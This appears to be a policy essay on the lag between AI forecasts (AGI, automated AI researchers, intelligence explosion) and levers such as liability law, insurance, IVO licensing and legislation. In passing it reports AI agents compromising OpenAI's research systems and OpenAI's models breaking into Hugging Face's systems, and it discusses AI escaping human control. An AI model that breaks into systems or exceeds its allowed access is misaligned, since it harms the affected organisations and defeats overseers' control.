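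Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026 that includes a trial of the same idea. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the trial runs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, and the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A verified developer can use its status as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and not if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

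Neither state can have approved an IVO yet, so we have to estimate how long the later steps will take. Suppose each state takes six months to receive and judge applications, and the first assessment takes another three.

| Step | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signs the law | September 2026 | May 2026 |
| Applications open | January 2028 | July 2027 |
| First IVO approved (estimate) | July 2028 | January 2028 |
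| First assessment finished (estimate) | October 2028 | April 2028 |
| Months from signature | 25 | 23 |

California's first assessment would come about 43 months after McNerney introduced the bill and almost nine years after Hadfield and Clark first published their idea in December 2019. California could finish its criteria early, but agencies often miss such deadlines, and Connecticut's department has to run its trial within its existing budget. Connecticut must evaluate the trial by the end of 2028, when it would have about eight months of completed assessments.

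Both states save some time by leaving the technical standards to the applicants. An IVO in Connecticut has to propose which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that level. As of July 2026, California's bill still had a seven-member commission write standards, and the state Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI.

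Qualified auditors may be harder to find than either timetable assumes. Industry groups opposing an auditing bill called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Fathom, which supported the bill, also told senators that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify.

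Other legislatures are further behind. A bill introduced in Ohio would give verified developers a presumption of reasonable care, similar to the one McNerney dropped. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills in Congress also rely on independent organisations, but neither has passed.

A government can get audits sooner by requiring them first and licensing the auditors later. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, as the Assembly committee describes it, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, while the government explored a licensing system. Illinois's frontier AI law requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for AI yet. The companies that signed the White House accord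 are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California has to say who is qualified. Audits that start this early depend on the auditors' own competence and honesty, because no public body has checked either.

### Whether private levers need liability law

Private pressure on AI companies may depend on law even where nobody plans a licensing system. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that without liability rules, insurers can't price AI risk, buyers can't make compliance a condition of purchase, and a private overseer's findings have no consequences. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs) as the remedy. If their argument holds in general, no form of private pressure can work until the necessary law is in place.

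Much of the law Hadfield and Freedman have in mind already exists. They note that tort law requires reasonable care and that people are already suing AI developers over chatbots and self-harm. Insurers and buyers can rely on those rules today, although they can't be sure how courts will apply them to AI.

The argument also overlooks insurance that covers a company's own losses. A ransomware victim has to restore its systems whether or not anybody sues, so cyber insurers could demand multi-factor authentication without a new liability statute. Similarly, fire insurers had to pay when buildings burned, so in 1894 they backed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

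Buyers can enforce a clause under ordinary contract law, or stop buying. OpenAI changed its policy on training with business customers' data three months after ChatGPT's release, though no AI statute required it. American railways adopted standard time zones in 1883, but Congress didn't write them into law until 1918. The railways didn't need the threat of a lawsuit because each gained from using the same clock as the others.

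Some of the other quick private rules covered conduct that older laws already regulated. The card networks cut off Pornhub within days of a newspaper column describing videos of abuse that were already illegal. Apple's tracking prompt asked for consent that European law already required.

Hadfield and Freedman's claim is therefore too broad, but it is right about harm to outsiders. Liability insurance pays only what the law makes the policyholder owe. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face had no contract to rely on and could insist on compensation only through the courts. The frontier AI catastrophes that people worry about most would also mainly harm outsiders, and private oversight has very little effect in such cases without liability law.

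### Developers choosing their overseers

Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a developer will look for the most lenient IVO. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, which put competing agencies under pressure to give good ratings. An IVO that wants a developer to come back next year would be under the same pressure. The Judiciary Committee had warned of a "race to the bottom" for the same reason.

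Supporters of IVOs often cite UL in reply, because manufacturers pay for its tests and people still trust the results. Weil answers that people who buy a toaster are also the people it might burn, so they insist on a credible safety mark. AI customers have less reason to be strict when an accident would mostly hurt other people.

California's law lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

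The state could remove this temptation by assigning an overseer to each developer and paying it from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested such a system in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much assignment achieved alone. Factory pollution is also easier to measure than a model's ability to cause a disaster. Still, nobody has evidence this good for AI auditors. Anthropic's framework suggests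 pooled or government funding, but neither California nor Connecticut adopted a system of assigning overseers.

Both states rely instead on the power to withdraw approval. Connecticut can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and this exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. California's agency must write procedures for ending a designation over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security. The threat of removal is weaker if only a handful of organisations qualify, since removing one might leave developers with few others to hire.

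Weil's deeper complaint is that a state would need expertise to catch a lenient IVO, and lacking that expertise was the reason for using IVOs. Hadfield and Clark's design partly addresses this, because a government can count fraudulent payments or car accidents without understanding the software that prevents them. But it can't judge an overseer by counting catastrophes, which may not happen for years, if ever. For those risks, it would need its own specialists to repeat some of the overseer's tests. California gets much less than that. Each IVO must report on its methods and funding, but no sooner than 12 months after designation, which would be July 2029 on the estimate above.

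Weil, like Trout, would require developers to buy insurance, and would have the insurers oversee them because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. But Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when a catastrophe is too large for it to cover.

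## Comparing the lags with AI forecasts

If California's plan for licensed overseers stays on schedule, the first overseer would finish an assessment in about October 2028, 22 months from now. Some people who build AI expect it to match humans at most mental work by then, while others don't expect that until the 2040s. Whether 22 months is quick enough depends on which forecast is right and on what it predicts, because forecasters use similar words for quite different events.

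### What the forecasters expect

In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress towards its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also said it had met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It gave no probability for the 2028 date.

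On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence that can do roughly the mental tasks most people can do) will arrive before 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI in two to three years, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029. Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg does for the minimal version. He means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

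Other forecasters watch for the automation of AI research because it might let each improvement in AI speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an early step in that process, the "superhuman AI researcher", will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI systems do research than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

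In November, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of that group, discussed the explosion itself with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes their positions. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

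The forecasters disagree mostly about whether better AI can keep producing more progress from a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become the main limits on research, which gives Erdil some support.

Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He sees a one-in-three chance that the current path leads within a year to superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

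Surveys have produced much later dates. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Chance by then | Months from early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | November 2027 | 33% | 11 |
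| Legg | Minimal AGI | End of 2027 | 65% | 13 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" | 13 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None given | 15 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given | 22 to 34 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | End of 2028 | Over 50% | 25 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | End of 2028 | About 20% | 25 |
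| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | About 160 |
| Survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 50% | About 240 |

### How the forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, expected far too little progress, and so did the public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, which is a reason to give less weight to the 2023 survey. Company leaders expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

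Applying that rule to OpenAI's longer target is a stretch, but it gives an idea of the uncertainty. If the rule means that company dates slip by up to a year, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2029. If it means that everything can take three times as long, the 18 months from September 2026 could become 54, moving the date to as late as March 2031.

Forecasters also revise their dates faster than most rules take effect. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for the work. A rule begun in January 2026 with a 36-month lag would take effect in January 2029. That was comfortably in time on Kokotajlo's January estimate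 but half a year late on his April estimate, even with no delay to the rule.

### The test

A lever is in time for an event if

lag + lead < forecast window

The lead is how long before the event the new conduct must start to make any difference. An order to withdraw a product needs almost no lead, but a rule on how developers train models needs months, because a model that finishes training before the rule applies may stay in use long afterwards.

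Nobody knows how long the window is, so we can only estimate the probability that a rule takes effect in time. If a legislature or an insurer starts work today on a rule with an 18-month lag and no lead, the rule takes effect in June 2028. Legg gives a 65% chance that Minimal AGI will exist by the end of 2027, which implies at least a 65% chance that the rule is late. A rule with a two-year lag takes effect in December 2028. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which implies about an 80% chance that this rule comes first. Kokotajlo's estimate implies a chance below 50%.

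The slower rule does better against Erdil's estimate than the faster rule does against Legg's only because the estimates are for different events. Legg's is for a system that can do what most people can do, and Erdil's is for an explosion. The first could happen without causing the second, so both estimates could be right, and averaging them would be meaningless.

Being late also matters more for an intelligence explosion than for Minimal AGI. After Minimal AGI, companies would still have insurers, customers and regulators, so a late rule could still change what they do. If an explosion ends with AI systems out of human control, as Kokotajlo fears, there may be nobody left who could be made to follow the rule.

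The test is harder to pass if a rule must take effect well before the explosion. If the two-year rule covers training and needs six months' lead, the explosion must not start before June 2029. Erdil told Patel that the feedback loop behind an explosion was 10–20% likely over the next three years. On that estimate, the rule would still have at least an 80% chance of coming first. June 2029 falls well inside the period in which Hassabis expects AGI, so a training rule meant to precede AGI could easily come too late.

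Lifland and colleagues, like Christiano, assume that nobody slows the developers down, so a lever that did slow them would lengthen the window. If an event is 13 months away and a government order halves the pace of progress after nine months, the remaining four months of work take eight, and the event moves to month 17. An insurance condition with a 16-month lag would then arrive one month before the event instead of three months after it.

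### What changes during a lag

A rule can be in time for a forecast event and still be out of date, because developers will have replaced the models that prompted it. In the year to 8 May 2026, METR added 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to the dated list of tested models in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and named two more that it hadn't measured. The dates show when METR published a result, not when the model came out. METR also skips some releases, and a few of the 13 weren't their maker's best model. As a rough count, though, 13 a year is probably not too high. In mid-November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two OpenAI models and two Google models as recent releases.

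METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time human experts take. The horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time at four months.

| Lag | Releases at 13 a year | Growth in time horizon if it doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
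|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 6 or 7 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 13 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 18 months | 19 or 20 | 5.9 times | 23 times |
| 24 months | 26 | 11 times | 64 times |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, or most of a day's programming. If a regulator wrote a rule with that model in mind, then after an 18-month lag the rule would apply to models that could do between 30 and 113 hours of such work, or roughly four working days to three working weeks.

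Recent estimates are uncertain, however. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rates in the table are therefore more reliable than the horizon lengths.

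Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that developers' own records show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. At an 80% success rate, the horizon extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its researchers' requests, and 41 times Google's figure. The horizon OpenAI measured also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

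Naam is probably right about ordinary research work. METR concedes that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and OpenAI reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But some dangerous uses of AI are more like METR's tests. An AI agent trying to hack into a system can check whether it has succeeded and try again if it hasn't.

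Two other measurements suggest that progress has sped up. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on a sample of the company's own code. One version of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new pace, OpenAI would make more progress on this measure in 18 months than it would have made in ten years at the old pace. The faster trend covers less than a year, so it may not last.

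METR also spent time inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR concluded capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, an 18-month lag contains as much progress as 36 months did at the old speed, with a range of 23 to 54 months. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and this estimate moved Lifland and colleagues' forecast to 2027.

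### The levers side by side

The ranges below start at the event that prompted action if the record identifies one. Otherwise they start at an announcement or a proposal, so many of them are minimums. Each range comes from only a few cases.

| Lever | Measured lag | Mainly reaches | How long the change lasts | Paper compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance condition at renewal | 16 to 33 months | Deployers | While most insurers insist on it | Likely, if insurers rely on forms |
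| Insurance cancelled in mid-term | 5 days to change the terms; effect on conduct unclear | Policyholders with such a clause | Until cover returns | Unlikely |
| Terms that a large buyer negotiates | 2 to 4 months | Frontier developers | While the buyer matters to the seller | Possible, as buyers can't easily check |
| Standard purchasing clause | 12 to 77 months | All suppliers, but developers only if it flows down | Until a new administration or a redesign | Likely, if suppliers vouch for themselves |
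| Cloud or model access suspended | 1 to 50 days | Deployers | Until the customer finds another supplier | Unlikely |
| Cloud default changed | 10 to 26 months | Deployers | Years | Unlikely, if software can check |
| App store or card network acts against one company | 4 to 128 days | App makers and websites | Often lasts, though banned material can move elsewhere | Possible |
| App store rule for everyone | 3 to 10 months | App makers | Years, with some workarounds | Likely for labels and report buttons |
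| Legislation | 12 to 76 months (4 for China's agency rules) | Both, depending on its scope | Years, but deadlines slip and conduct can slide back | Likely for consent and disclosure |
| Government order to one company | 1 to 39 days | Frontier developers | Weeks, plus any promises made to end it | Unlikely |
| Voluntary commitments | About 5 months to the first deadline | Frontier developers | While the government takes an interest | Very likely |
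| Licensed private overseers | 23 to 25 months from signature (estimate) | Developers that volunteer | Unknown | Depends on who picks the overseer |

Most of the measures that can take effect within Legg's 13 months act on one company at a time, after something has gone wrong. The main exceptions are app store rules and the quickest cloud defaults, which apply more to firms that use AI than to firms that train it. The measures listed for frontier developers are either very fast and narrow, like a government order, or slow and general, like most statutes.

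Whether a lag is short enough depends on what the lever is for as well as on the forecast. The three jobs people most often want these levers to do have very different lead times.

### Stopping a released product

A government order, a suspension or an app store removal can stop a product within days or weeks, with almost no lead time. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon's warning. Even Christiano's 11 months is many times longer than these lags.

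It could do this because Fable ran on Anthropic's servers. No order can recall a model whose files other people have copied, whether the developer published them or somebody stole them. For this reason, Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models' weights and their research secrets. Otherwise, Christiano argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and American developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

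Officials would also have to negotiate repeatedly. Commerce and Anthropic took 18 days to settle their dispute over Fable 5. With 13 releases a year, a team of officials that spent 18 days on each, one at a time, would negotiate for 234 days a year. Most releases wouldn't need this much negotiation, but without an agreed test nobody can tell in advance which ones would.

Stopping a sale may also have little effect on the events that Kokotajlo and Lifland worry about, because a developer that can't sell an automated AI researcher can still use it to develop the next one.

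### Making deployers add a safeguard

Safeguards for deployers have more time to take effect than safeguards for developers, because a developer may use a new system in-house for a while before selling it, and customers then need time to build it into their work. If those two steps together take four months, a safeguard for deployers has 17 months, instead of 13, to be in place before the effects of Legg's Minimal AGI.

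Several levers can take effect within 17 months. An app store rule takes up to ten months, and Microsoft needed ten to extend its login check to every organisation using the main Azure site. A developer can move faster by rewriting its usage policy, as Anthropic did in 2025 with a month's notice. An insurance condition would reach the typical policyholder after 16 months, but customers of slower insurers would get it much later. GSA's data clause also fits, at 15 months from Trump's order, but it covers only GSA's contracts.

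These times hold only if everyone already knows which safeguard to ask for, and insurers have not yet found an AI equivalent of multi-factor authentication. If they needed a year to agree on one, the typical policyholder's lag would grow from 16 months to 28. That would be too late for Legg's date but early enough for Hassabis's.

The safeguard also has to keep working as models improve. A doctor can check an AI-written note in a minute or two, but checking three weeks of an AI agent's programming takes much longer, so a rule that requires human review becomes either very expensive or a formality. Software-enforced limits, such as which files an agent may open or how much it may spend, should remain effective for longer because applying them doesn't take more work as tasks get longer.

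If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median forecast, almost any lever would make deployers add a safeguard in time. It would then be reasonable to wait for better evidence about which safeguards work before making one compulsory.

### Changing what happens inside a developer

Developers can change their own training quickly. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Compliance time can therefore be as short as days. When an outsider wants such a change, nearly all of the lag is time spent finding out what is happening and deciding what to require.

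OpenAI's figures also show how easily a restriction on one model can fail to achieve its purpose. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. But the computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. A rule meant to slow AI research would have to cover all of a developer's computing power, or researchers would move to whichever models the rule left out.

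Outsiders can seldom examine a developer's internal work without its permission. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, but it means that legislators, insurers and buyers who have to set rules get METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

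Legg's window is 13 months, and training needs six months of lead time, so a lever must work within seven months. Buyers have managed that once, when OpenAI stopped training on business customers' data three months after ChatGPT's release. Slowing its research would be a far greater sacrifice for OpenAI, and customers have no obvious reason to ask for it. The September accord also has deadlines within seven months, but companies can easily meet them formally without changing what they do.

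Legislation could require much more. If the SAFE AI Act moved as fast as the Take It Down Act, most of its duties would begin in June 2029. With a six-month lead, they would affect models in use from December 2029, three years from now. That is later than every date Hassabis, Legg, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project have given. Erdil's 10–20% covers almost exactly the same three years, which implies at least an 80% chance that the act would come first. Someone who agrees with Erdil can sensibly put most of their effort into a good statute, but someone who agrees with Kokotajlo needs something that works in 2027, such as the act's almost immediate emergency power to halt a model.

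Developers could also limit themselves without waiting for a law. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's loss curve in reply.

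Companies already measure loss, so they could start as soon as they agreed on the limits. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that limiting loss has drawbacks. Loss captures only the first stage of training, and models learn to write code and solve scientific problems in the second, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still build a much better AI researcher. The developer could also drop the limit whenever a rival pulled ahead, unless a government or a large customer gave it a reason not to.
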